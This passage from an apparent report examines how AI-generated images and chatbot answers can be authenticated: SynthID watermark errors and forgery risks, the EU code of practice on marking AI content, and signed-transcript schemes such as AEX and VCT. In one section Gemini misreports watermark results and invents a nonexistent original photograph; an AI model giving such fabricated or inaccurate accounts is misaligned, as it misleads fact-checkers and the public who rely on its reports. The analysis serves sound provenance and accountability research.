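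The developer said he had not gone further on removal than confusing the decoder until it failed. Weatherbed hadn't tried the tool and couldn't confirm that it worked, but thought it didn't let casual users add or remove the mark. The report therefore supports insertion only with one developer's claim, which Google rejects.

Gowal and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat forgery as a real threat. They trained the encoder to make each mark depend on the picture, so that a mark copied from one picture shouldn't register on another. They also explored a second check that compares a picture with stored embeddings of known outputs. Like a similar check that C2PA suggests, it would catch a mark on an unrelated photograph but not an altered copy of a genuine output. They aim to make attacks difficult and expensive, and don't expect perfect security. A company can update its decoder at any time, but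 it has to keep recognizing pictures in circulation that an older encoder marked, so the weaknesses of those older marks remain.

### A mix-up in the chat and a hoax exposed

The fact-checking site Lead Stories ran the best-controlled test of the year in July, after Gemini had given the site's staff contradictory answers about one video. In *Warning*, Schenk looked for a pattern in Gemini's answers using files whose origin he knew. He had Gemini draw and animate a robot, and he took a phone photograph and shot a short clip of a human.

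He then opened four separate chats. In each, he uploaded one file, asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, and did the same with its counterpart. Two chats began with the real file and two with the AI one. All four times, Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file, so it reported two genuine files as watermarked and two AI files as unwatermarked. Colleagues reproduced the error with other files, and it also appeared when the first file was an image and the second a video.

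Schenk suspected that the chatbot was confusing the detector's results, and recommended a fresh chat for every file. On July 16 Google told him it had released a fix worldwide, and his retest seemed to confirm that it worked. The bug, at least in this form, doesn't explain the January case. It made Gemini repeat its answers, whereas The Intercept's reporters got different answers for different files in their first check and then a changed answer for the same picture.

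Also in July, the detector helped expose a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. The picture had spread on Reddit and X while he was out of public view after an emergency call in June. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, and TNW's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026) reports that the mark had survived screenshots and reposting. Despite that title, The Intercept had already credited the tool with exposing a fake arrest photograph of Nicolás Maduro. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) notes that this works only if the image generator embeds a mark that the checking tool can find.

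A watermark result alone couldn't have settled the McConnell case, because a finding of "all or part" would also be true of a genuine hospital photograph that somebody had sharpened with an AI editor. The result was persuasive because nobody had produced a real photograph that the picture could have come from, and because a watermark was unsurprising in a hoax.

Fact-checkers also use the mark to identify the company whose tools made an image. In September, Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) relied on a SynthID watermark to trace a fake picture of the British home secretary to OpenAI's tools.

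### October's invented original and five politicians' pictures

On the day the public website opened, Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, reported a different kind of failure in the chatbot. Gizmodo, Novak's outlet, had used Gemini to make a picture of Donald Trump and Texas attorney general Ken Paxton on a golf course with the McDonald's mascot Grimace. When the journalists uploaded the picture, Gemini correctly answered that AI had generated or edited it, but added that the original photograph, without Grimace, dated from March 2024. The journalists could find no such photograph, and when they asked for it, Gemini linked to a picture of the two men shaking hands.

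A watermark can't show whether a picture was wholly generated or edited from a photograph, and here the chatbot made up that part of its answer. Someone who trusted the full answer would have concluded that the golf outing was real and only the mascot was fake.

Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labeled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images denied that AI was used. Full Fact called the images "apparently real", and Google updated the detector after the investigation.

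This case is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a positive result, but it is weaker evidence than Schenk's test. Schenk took his own photograph and knew what had happened to it, whereas a politician may not know what an aide, a designer or a phone's photo editor did to a picture before it went online. The update doesn't establish the cause either. Google could have changed the threshold because the decoder was finding marks that weren't there, or it could have changed how the tool describes pictures with a trivial AI edit.

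### Four ways to get a misleading answer

| Cause | What goes wrong | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark signal | The decoder finds a mark in an unmarked picture or misses a real one | Whether other copies of the picture give the same result |
| Chatbot | Gemini misreports the decoder's result, doesn't run it or adds invented details | Whether a new chat and the standalone website agree |
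| Small AI edit to a real photograph | The result is correct, but a reader takes the whole picture to be fake | Whether an unedited original exists |
| Forgery | Somebody adds the mark to a picture the company's AI never touched | Whether an unmarked original exists, though that alone doesn't prove forgery |

Chatbot errors are the easiest for the public to catch. The website doesn't use the chatbot, but its results can differ from Gemini's without either being wrong. According to Google's help page, Gemini recognizes only watermarks from Google's own tools, so a picture from ChatGPT could test negative in Gemini and positive on the website.

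Results are harder to interpret for small edits. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) describes how Google Photos has, since February 2025, marked real photographs that people edit with one of its generative tools. Some changes, such as recoloring a small flower in the background, may be too small for the mark to be detected. A larger but harmless edit, such as a new sky, can leave a mark that casts doubt on the whole photograph, as erasing a detail did in Microsoft's example. Gemini indicates which portions of a video contain a watermark, but Google's help page describes no equivalent for regions of a still image.

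The photographer's original file can help explain a disputed result. Suppose one of the five politicians still had the camera file and ran it through the website. If the original tested negative and the posted copy positive, somebody probably edited the picture with AI or added a mark along the way. If both tested positive, the most likely explanations would be a decoder error or AI processing in the phone. An outsider who has only the posted copy can't make this comparison.

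The public also cannot tell a decoder error from a good forgery, because both look like an ordinary positive. Google can see the score, read the payload and, if it has kept embeddings of its outputs, search them. An accused developer would therefore be asking people to trust evidence that only it can inspect, as Google did with the fake AI Overviews screenshots.

### How often the detector is wrong

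These cases prove that the public tools have returned false or contradictory answers, but not how often, because journalists write about failures and striking successes, and hardly anyone reports an unremarkable check. Google says people had used SynthID verification in the Gemini app 50 million times by May 2026. If half of those checks involved unmarked files, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have produced 25,000 wrong flags, and a rate of one in a million would have produced 25. A handful of news stories is consistent with either rate.

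The published figures come from a benchmark in which Gowal and colleagues applied 30 kinds of alteration to 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. SynthID-O found 99.98% of the marked pictures when the alterations varied randomly in strength and 99.72% when all were at their most severe. The best competing method found 90.6% and 83.4%. For the comparison, the researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. That figure is not the measured false-positive rate of the service the public uses, which Google doesn't seem to have published.

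The detector also misses images outside the benchmark. A fact-checking unit at the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, saw it fail on a photograph of a screen displaying a Google AI image (EBU, 2026). Someone who wants to hide a picture's origin could do the same with a phone.

Even if the detector's error rate were known, interpreting a flag would also require considering how rare marked pictures are, as with the earlier detector of synthetic media whose flags were mostly wrong. Most official photographs of politicians are probably genuine, so a flag on one is more likely to be a mistake than a flag on an anonymous post.

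## The European Union's code of practice on marking AI content

Anthropic and OpenAI began watermarking text in 2026 because of Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. The article requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark the audio, images, video and text their systems generate so that software can detect that AI made or altered them. Within the limits of current technology, the marking must also be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (able to work with other systems), with allowance for its cost and the type of content. The article sets no error rates, and these requirements don't address exact wording.

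The obligation took effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law gave providers of systems already on the market before that date until December 2 (Article 111(4), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*). The extension was meant to let providers adapt without disrupting the market, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendment came into force on July 27 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the original deadline.

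A voluntary code of practice fills in the detail. Six independent experts wrote it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, and the final version came out on June 10, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) uses "will" for measures that signatories must carry out, and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. A separate part of the code covers the visible labels that users of AI systems must put on deepfakes and some published text.

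### Requirements for each kind of content

The drafters concluded that no single technique meets all four of the Act's requirements, so most content needs two marks.

| Output | Signed metadata | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Required | Required |
| Text in a file, such as a PDF or Word document | Required | Required from 200 tokens |
| Plain text of 200 tokens or more | Not required | Required |
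| Plain text under 200 tokens | Not required | Not required |

One mark is enough for a system built into a physical product, mainly for instruction, if the product keeps its output from getting out.

The metadata must record that AI generated or manipulated the content, and the provider must sign and timestamp that record. The code encourages but doesn't require naming the company or describing the edit. Read literally, it requires the signature to cover the record but doesn't say that the signature must also cover the picture or document. But signatories must also follow established metadata standards, and under C2PA's standard the signature binds the exact file. An image will therefore normally have one content-binding signal and one edit-tolerant signal.

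For plain text, the code calls for only the edit-tolerant signal because, in the drafters' words, plain text "cannot transport metadata". That claim was already debatable in June, since C2PA's invisible-character manifests existed by then. But these manifests are so easily lost that requiring them might not have achieved much.

The marking on a patient's drug answer can therefore depend on how she receives it. If the answer appears in a chat window, the provider must watermark it. If she exports it from the chatbot as a PDF, the provider must also attach signed metadata, which would normally protect the exact wording. The boundary between these categories is unclear, since the glossary gives text shown on a website as an example of plain text, but text inside an HTML file as an example of the kind that also requires metadata.

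The drafters chose 200 tokens because current methods can watermark text of that length with "at least a basic level of reliability", and they expect to lower the cutoff. The drug answer has exactly 200 tokens, so it is just too long for the exemption. An answer of 150 tokens, or about 110 words, needs no mark, although it could easily contain a dangerous mistake. Protection is still inconsistent just above the cutoff, as OpenAI's tests on 200-token passages showed.

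### What the drafters dropped

The December 2025 first draft would have given plain text more protection. The *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann et al., 2025) would have required a "provenance certificate", a signed manifest that users could show to third parties as a certified version of an output. It would also have required providers to keep fingerprints or logs of their outputs "where necessary" to make up for weaknesses in the other marks. For text, it suggested logging, which means storing the output word for word. Since moderate rewording defeats a text watermark, logging or fingerprinting would probably have been "necessary" for most chatbots.

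In March, the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) made both requirements optional.

| | First draft | Second draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed certificate for plain text | Required | Encouraged | Absent |
| Fingerprints or logs | Required where necessary | Optional | Optional |
| Confidence in a detection result | Scores required | Indication required where feasible | Absent |
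| Text too short to need a watermark | No exemption | Text that can't be marked reliably | Under 200 tokens |

In their introduction to the second draft, the drafters explain that they had made voluntary whatever went beyond the Act's obligations, but they don't name those measures. For fingerprints and logs, both later versions mention trade-offs with privacy and security, as well as cost and the difficulty of working at scale.

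The argument about scope is reasonable for the certificate, which would be a separate document that the user holds and wouldn't help a stranger who found the text online tell that AI wrote it. The argument is less convincing for logs, because a provider can use them to detect its own output, and recital 133 of the AI Act lists logging and fingerprints among the suitable techniques. The recital also lists cryptographic methods for proving authenticity, though recitals aren't binding.

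Privacy is a good reason to be careful with logs but not a reason to drop the certificate, because a provider can issue one by signing the answer and handing it over, without keeping a copy.

A provider that chooses to log must follow rules that limit the log's value as evidence. It may record only outputs, must let users control what it logs and for how long, and must delete the records once they have served their purpose. If a user blames the model for a false claim, a log without the prompt can't show that the user dictated it. A forger could also turn logging off before requesting the answer they plan to alter.

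### Whether the quality requirements cover exact wording

A provider can apparently comply fully with the code by using a text watermark that gives the same result whether the text says "safe" or "dangerous". Two of the code's quality requirements could contradict this reading.

The code defines reliability as how accurately the tools distinguish AI content from other content. Providers must measure error rates on varied samples, including material their systems didn't make. The altered drug answer is still almost entirely the model's text, so flagging it as AI content isn't an error under this definition.

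The robustness requirement makes the problem worse. Marks must survive typical processing as far as is feasible, and the examples include paraphrasing, repeated translation and "lexical substitution" (replacing words). Changing "safe" to "dangerous" is a lexical substitution. A watermark that broke at this edit would give an accuser better evidence about the wording but would be less robust.

The best counterargument comes from the part of the same requirement on attacks. Providers must assess how well their tools resist malicious copying and modification, measured by whether the tools can verify that nobody has altered a mark "to misrepresent the origin of the content". A lawyer could argue that passing off an edited answer as the model's own words misrepresents its origin. Cocktail, the watermark with one robust and one fragile signal, would be one way to detect this.

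That argument probably fails because the clause protects the mark, and a one-word edit leaves the watermark working as designed. Providers have to assess how well their marking techniques resist attacks, but they choose which attacks are plausible enough to test and don't have to reach a set level of resistance. The code also applies its quality requirements to all of a provider's techniques taken together. For images, signed metadata can reveal tampering that a watermark misses, but plain text has no second technique to fall back on.

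The code requires each provider to let people check whether its own system generated or manipulated the content, not just whether some AI was involved. This check can still be imprecise, since businesses that rent a model may rely on its maker's watermark and detector. A positive result on advice from a clinic's chatbot, for example, might identify the model but not which of the many products built on it gave the advice. For plain text, none of the marks the code requires shows whether the model wrote the text exactly as it appears.

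### Checking a text under the code

Providers must generally offer detection to the public for free, but they may restrict detectors for plain-text watermarks to verified experts until the technology improves. Bontcheva and colleagues justify this restriction by citing the risk of misleading results. The experts who must get access include regulators, journalists and researchers. These are much the same groups that can apply to use Anthropic's detector, and both lists leave out patients and their lawyers. OpenAI's stricter access rule looks narrower than the code allows, unless the company admits journalists and regulators in another way.

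Anyone who gets a detection result can ask for it as a signed file containing a hash of the submitted content, a timestamp and an identifier for the detector. This file is the only content-binding signal the code requires for plain text, and it certifies the detector's result, not the model's original answer. If a journalist had a patient's text checked, the file would help the patient because the developer couldn't later deny that its detector had flagged that exact text. But a forger with access to the detector could get an equally genuine file for the altered drug answer, and it would look more official than a screenshot.

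The receipt also needn't include how strong the detection was. Both drafts had required some measure of confidence, which matters for a short text that might have barely passed the threshold. Providers can still choose to report what share of the content their system produced or where its changes are.

A lawsuit can last longer than the detection software it relies on, and the code does help with this problem. A provider that retires a detector must replace it with one that works at least as well and still recognizes older marks. If it stops without a replacement, it must give the detector to the authorities.

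By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, so that people don't have to try each company's tool in turn. They can share a detector, for example, or add a publicly readable "signpost" that identifies the right one. The code's second draft required a public watermark of this kind for images, audio and video, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). That draft acknowledged that such a mark can't provide security guarantees, so a signpost should tell people where to check and should not count as evidence of origin.

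### Signatories and the finding of adequacy

By November 18, 103 organizations had signed the providers' part and 266 had signed at least one part, according to the European Commission (2026). Those providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, Apple, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. The law still applies to them if they supply such systems in the EU, and they must show that their own methods are adequate. The Commission warns that different national authorities will assess this case by case.

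The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found the code adequate. The Commission promises signatories legal certainty as a result. That promise seems a little too strong, because according to the code, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, and according to recital 41 of the amending law, such codes create no presumption of conformity. The finding also covers only the duties to mark and label content, not whether the marks are adequate for proving in court what a model wrote.

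Companies had reasons to find even the final code demanding. They must watermark plain text, although the drafters accept that the result may be less reliable, and they must run a free detector for it. Smaller firms can rely on a model supplier's watermark, and those with fewer than a million monthly users can charge for heavy use of a costly detector, except by regulators, journalists and other protected groups. In July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) presented the decision as an extension of Google's work on C2PA and SynthID. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) described the announcement as openly critical of the regime in places.

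For someone harmed by a chatbot's answer, the bigger weakness is that a provider can follow every mandatory measure and still leave them with no proof of the answer's wording. Changing the cutoff or improving the watermark wouldn't fix this. Restoring the certificate would cost providers little, but it would help only people who had downloaded one before the dispute began.

She could also complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises companies running chatbots on their own models. The amending law lets the office inspect such a company, demand access to its systems and order it to keep data needed to assess its compliance. But the office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. Even if an investigation established that the company's watermark was defective, she would still need other evidence that the model had told her the drug was safe.

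## Signed records of conversations with a model

The best evidence of what a model told a patient is a record of the conversation. Chat records have been central to several lawsuits, but in the best-known cases the parties argued about what the conversations meant, not whether the wording was genuine. A signed record would matter most if someone disputed the wording.

### Chat records in court

The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco in August 2025. According to Business Today (2025), they had found more than 3,000 pages of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. Their *First Amended Complaint* quotes some exchanges with their exact times, and PolitiFact worked partly from transcripts that the family supplied. OpenAI had its own copy, and The Independent reports that the company confirmed the logs were accurate but said they lacked the full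 context.

The two sides have since argued about which parts of the record to read. In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI relied on a "full reading of his chat history" and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the complaint used "selective portions" of the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. According to the family's complaint, OpenAI's systems had also flagged 377 of the boy's messages, which was information that wasn't on the phone.

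*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an earlier case over the death of a Florida teenager, also relies on what a chatbot told him. In May 2025, the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's free-speech argument at that stage.

In a defamation case, the person suing may never have seen the chat. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023 because ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. He wasn't, and the lawsuit the journalist had asked about didn't involve him. Only the journalist and OpenAI could have had a record of the exchange. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly for two reasons that didn't depend on whether ChatGPT had written the claim: the journalist hadn't believed it, and ChatGPT had warned him that it could be wrong.

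These cases avoided the problem that Google described in 2024, when it complained of faked screenshots of AI Overviews and readers had no record to check them against. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for verifiable chat transcripts, points out that the records in *Raine* and *Garcia* had no cryptographic protection. Their authenticity depended on things like access to a device, trust in the company's logs, or an admission. An admission is good evidence, but a company can decline to make one.

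The question is likely to come up more often. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe new suits by eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that families are still testing in a San Francisco court whether the law can hold the company responsible. Chat records can also be evidence against users. Xing and colleagues cite a criminal affidavit that used a defendant's questions to ChatGPT to infer his intent.

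### A signature on every answer

The simplest remedy is for the provider to sign each answer together with the question. If $Q$ is the question, $A$ the answer and $t$ the time, the provider computes

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(Q \,\|\, A \,\|\, t)\big)$$

where $H$ is a cryptographic hash and $sk$ is the provider's secret key. The app gives the patient $\sigma$ along with the answer. She can later show a court all four values, and the court can check them without the provider's help. Including the question prevents the kind of swap in the steak example. The certificate that the EU's drafters dropped from their code of practice would have worked in much the same way.

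Signed records help an honest accuser who kept the file, but they don't help a framed developer. A forger can say that he copied the text out of the chat and never saved the signature, which is what most honest people do. Suppose 95% of the genuine answers that people quote arrive without a signature, as all forgeries do. A missing signature then raises the odds of forgery by only about 5% (a factor of 1/0.95). If apps attached signatures so reliably that only 10% of genuine quotations lacked one, the factor would be 10, which would be useful evidence but still wouldn't clear the developer.

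In an August 2024 update to a post about provenance, OpenAI said it was in the early stages of exploring signed metadata for text, an alternative to the watermark it had built but not released. It argued that signed metadata would have no false positives, whereas even a watermark with a low error rate would produce many across a large volume of text. At three errors in 100,000, a billion unmarked texts would produce 30,000 false flags. The argument is sound for false positives, but signed metadata would miss every answer pasted without it. When OpenAI began marking ChatGPT's text in the EU in 2026, it used a watermark.

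### Binding a request to its response

*AEX*, a proposal from March 2026, specifies how to sign responses for companies that rent a model through an API. The signing service puts the request into a standard form, so that spacing and field order don't matter, and hashes it. It does the same with the response, signs the two hashes together, and adds the result to the response as one extra field, so existing software keeps working.

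Models usually send an answer in pieces as they write it. AEX covers these with a chain that starts from the hash of the request. If $P_i$ is the $i$-th piece, then

$$c_i = H\big(c_{i-1} \,\|\, H(i \,\|\, P_i)\big)$$

and the service signs the last value. Removing, adding or reordering a piece changes that value. The service can also sign checkpoints along the way. Suppose an answer begins "It is safe to drink alcohol with this drug" and continues "once you have stopped taking it for three days", but the connection drops between the two. The first half can still verify, but the checker reports it as the start of an incomplete answer. Somebody who deliberately cuts off the second half gets the same result.

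The scheme also allows for middlemen, such as a clinic's software that adds instructions to the patient's question or filters the model's reply. Each trusted middleman can sign a receipt that links the hash of what it received to the hash of what it passed on. The receipts would show that the clinic changed the model's answer, but not how, because they contain hashes instead of text.

A valid AEX signature can still mislead in two ways. First, the client chooses which parts of the request the signature covers. If it leaves out the messages, the answer is no longer tied to the question, although the record does list what the signature covers. Second, the client resends the earlier conversation with every chat API request, including the model's previous replies, and it can make those replies up. A user could insert a fabricated reply that calls the drug safe, ask the model to summarize the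 conversation, and get a genuine signature over the whole exchange. The signature would show that the fabricated reply was part of the request, but a journalist could easily think the model wrote that reply.

AEX is more useful against impostors. It cites an audit of 17 unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models and appeared in 187 research papers. Almost 46% of the endpoints the auditors checked failed a test of the model's identity. If one of these services gives dangerous advice under a developer's name, the developer can point out that the response lacks its signature. A missing signature is stronger evidence here than in an ordinary chat, because AEX lets a client require one, and a service that can't provide it should then return an error.

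In a small AEX prototype that used a simulated model, checking a signed response took about 0.5 milliseconds in the simplest case and 1.5 milliseconds in the slowest of the five cases tested. Checking time is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle. But AEX records each response separately, so it can't show that there were no other responses.

### Why a denial needs a complete log

A signature can prove that the model wrote something, but to prove that the model didn't write something, the developer needs a list of everything it did write and must give others reason to believe the list is complete.

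A developer's own log is most credible when it hurts the developer. When OpenAI confirmed the Raine transcripts, nobody had reason to suspect it of inventing them. If it had replied that it could find no such conversation, the family would have had to take its word or rely on the records on the phone. A developer can delete or change an entry, or never write it. Chaining the entries with hashes and publishing the latest hash every day would expose later changes, but not an entry the developer never recorded. A patient who holds a signed answer that is missing from the log can prove that the log is incomplete.

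Logs can also be incomplete for ordinary reasons. In news publishers' copyright case against OpenAI, the judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the order excluded temporary chats and ones that users had deleted. The exclusion was reasonable because the case concerned how often ChatGPT reproduces articles. But if the question were whether ChatGPT had ever written a particular sentence, failing to find it in those 20 million conversations would not rule it out.

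The search must also find text whose wording has changed, as the semantic searches described earlier do, and it must cover the right records. A person who blames a chatbot may have used a second account, a friend's account, or no account at all. A developer can convincingly deny that the text came from one identified account much more easily than it can deny that the text came from any of its users.

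### A transcript that both sides sign

Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT), proposed by Xing and colleagues in June 2026, aims to provide a signed record of one account's conversations. The provider stores the conversations, but the user's device and the provider both sign a short value that depends on all of them.

Suppose the patient asks three questions: what the drug treats, whether she can drink with it, and how long the drug stays in her body. VCT hashes each question and answer together with the hash of the exchange before it:

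$$n_1 = H(0 \,\|\, Q_1 \,\|\, A_1 \,\|\, s_1), \quad n_2 = H(n_1 \,\|\, Q_2 \,\|\, A_2 \,\|\, s_2), \quad n_3 = H(n_2 \,\|\, Q_3 \,\|\, A_3 \,\|\, s_3)$$

Here $s_i$ stands for the model's settings, details of any uploaded files and the time. If anyone changes "safe" to "dangerous" in $A_2$, both $n_2$ and $n_3$ change.

Chats aren't always a single line, because users can ask for a new answer or edit an old question. If the patient regenerates the second answer and gets $A_2'$, VCT keeps both versions and starts a branch from the first exchange, ending in $n_2' = H(n_1 \,\|\, Q_2 \,\|\, A_2' \,\|\, s_2')$. The conversation root combines the ends of the branches:

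$$C = H(n_3 \,\|\, n_2')$$

If the model wrote "dangerous" the first time and "safe" the second, the developer can't later claim that the first answer was the only one.

The account root combines the conversation roots in the same way. If this is the third of four conversations on the account, the root is

$$R = H\big(H(C_1 \,\|\, C_2) \,\|\, H(C_3 \,\|\, C_4)\big)$$

To prove that $C_3$ belongs to $R$, the patient needs only $C_4$ and $H(C_1 \,\|\, C_2)$, so she doesn't have to reveal the other conversations. The number of extra hashes grows slowly with the number of conversations, and in the prototype's largest test, with 100 conversations, a proof took 256 bytes.

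After each exchange, the provider signs the new root $R$ with the time and sends it to the patient's device with a proof of what changed. The device checks that this change alone turns the last root it accepted into the new one, and then signs the same root. The provider's signature stops it from disowning the conversation. The patient's signature protects the provider if she claims that another chat took place on this account, because the provider can open the record and show that she signed a root without it.

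### Sharing and deletion

Suppose she wants to give a journalist only the second exchange. If she sent $Q_2$, $A_2$ and the root, the journalist would still need the third exchange to calculate $n_3$. VCT therefore copies the chosen exchanges into a new, independent chain, and both sides sign its end. Before signing, her device checks that those exchanges come from the signed account. The journalist needs only the excerpt and the two signatures.

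This works only if the provider cooperates. If the dispute has begun and the provider refuses to sign an excerpt, she has to fall back on the account root and disclose the rest of that branch. The excerpt also contains no link to the messages she left out. If her first message had asked the model to play a reckless doctor in a story, the journalist would see a correctly signed answer without that instruction. Xing and colleagues list selective disclosure by users as a threat, but a signed excerpt doesn't prevent it. A dispute like the one over "selective portions" in *Raine* would still require the whole conversation.

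When a user deletes a conversation, VCT removes or hides the text but keeps a marker in its place:

$$C^{\text{del}} = H(\text{"DEL\_SESSION"} \,\|\, C \,\|\, t_{\text{del}})$$

Her device signs the new account root, so the provider can't quietly delete a conversation and blame her. If she saved an exact copy of the whole conversation, including the settings and times, she can still recompute $C$ and show that the conversation was once in her account. Without that copy, the marker shows only that a conversation existed.

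The same is true if the provider loses the text, because VCT doesn't require the user's device to keep it. The device stores little more than the latest root, the signatures and some keys. A user who wants evidence against the provider needs to save her own copy of the conversation in advance.

### Weak points in the design

A provider could show one history to the patient's phone and another to her laptop. VCT therefore has her devices compare their signed roots. If both devices are up to date but their roots differ, the signed roots are evidence that the provider cheated.

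But as Xing and colleagues describe it, the check a court would run accepts any two different roots with valid signatures as proof that the provider cheated. An honest provider signs a new root after every exchange, so a user could present Monday's root and Tuesday's and pass the check. The court would also need to know that neither root was a later version of the other. This looks fixable, since the provider keeps a history of signed changes and could produce it, but the published check doesn't require it to.

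The user's signature also depends on software she probably didn't write. Most people use a chatbot through the developer's own app, which would hold the user's key and decide whether the checks had passed. If the app signed whatever the server sent, she would have a valid signature on a record she never saw. The security proofs assume the device signs only after checking, so in practice someone other than the developer would have to supply the software or at least inspect it.

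Xing and colleagues wrote a prototype in Python and ran it on a laptop processor. The times below are in milliseconds and exclude time spent on the network, the disk and the model.

| Operation | Almost empty account, very short text | 100 conversations, very short text | 20 conversations, realistic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or delete something | about 0.3 | about 7 | about 9 |
| Merge changes from several devices | about 0.3 | 18.5 | 58.3 |
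| Check a shared excerpt | 0.17 | about 0.24 | 1.52 |

These delays are too short for a user to notice. The hashes and signatures also take up little space. In the realistic test, where each exchange had about 21 KB of text, they added about 21 KB to the whole account's 2.3 MB of text, or 0.9%. Their size hardly depends on the length of the text, so the percentage is much higher for short chats. With placeholder text of about 41 bytes per exchange, the extra data was three times as large as the text. The extra data also accumulates, and the researchers say that long-lived accounts may need a way to archive old records.

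### Cases that a signed record doesn't reach

Even when a conversation has a signed record, a screenshot or retyped copy of an answer carries no signature. Someone with access to the record can check the copy against it, but a stranger who finds the copy online can't. A recoverable watermark would help that stranger more, but nobody has yet built one that works on ordinary prose.

Signatures from both sides also don't protect people outside the conversation if the two sides collude. A user and a dishonest employee of the provider who want to blame a clinic can invent a conversation, sign it with both keys and backdate it to last year. An independent timestamp would reveal that the date was false, but not that the conversation was invented. Xing and colleagues exclude collusion from their analysis. They first assume that either side may cheat, but later describe the participants in the security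 analysis as "honest-but-curious", meaning that they follow the rules but try to learn more than they should.

A thief who had the provider's signing key could do the same with his own account. The user's key raises a smaller problem. VCT derives it from her password and a secret on her device, so changing the password would produce a new key, and verifiers would need to know that both keys were hers. The proposal leaves key replacement and recovery to other work. A user who regrets a conversation could also claim that someone had stolen her key.

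The scheme doesn't cover open-weight models. Anyone can run one on a private computer, so its developer has no log of the conversation and doesn't sign it. If somebody blames the developer for an output, an investigator can run the same model with the same question and settings to see whether the output is plausible, but this wouldn't prove that the model wrote it.

The last problem is privacy. OpenAI (2025) objected to the order for 20 million conversations partly because, by the publishers' own account, only 0.001% to 0.006% of them (200 to 1,200) might support the publishers' case. Handing over the sample would reduce the privacy of everyone else in it. A user who holds her own record can disclose her chats without exposing anyone else's. But the record also makes it harder for her to deny her own questions. VCT has this effect, unlike some secure messaging systems, which deliberately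 let people deny what they wrote. Hashes can also leak information. According to AEX, somebody who holds the hash of a short, predictable request can guess its text and check the guess, unless the request also contained a random number.

### What EU product liability law adds

An accuser who has no signed record may be able to make the developer produce its logs. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. Products put on the market earlier stay under the old rules.

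Under Article 9, a person claiming compensation must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. If she then asks, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. A patient with medical records and a screenshot might well meet the first requirement, and the developer's record of her conversation would be the obvious evidence to request. The defendant can also request evidence from her, so a developer that suspects a forgery could ask for her phone.

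Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but eases it. A court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered. The same applies if the claimant shows that the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty proving them because the case is technically complex. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

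The presumption for failing to disclose strongly discourages a developer from hiding a log but gives it little reason to keep one, because the duty covers only evidence that the defendant has. If the developer deleted the chat months earlier under an ordinary privacy policy, it has nothing to disclose, and the patient would have to rely on one of the other presumptions. A court that presumes the product was defective also hasn't found that the model wrote a particular sentence, although the two questions would be hard to separate in a case about dangerous advice.

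The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover damage to reputation, so someone in Mark Walters's position couldn't use it.

It is also uncertain whether wrong advice counts as a defect. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a woman who had left grated horseradish on her skin for hours because a newspaper's health tip said hours instead of minutes. The court held that the advice was a service, separate from the printed paper, so the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot developer could make the same argument. The patient's lawyer could reply that the software itself generated the advice, and that software is now a product.
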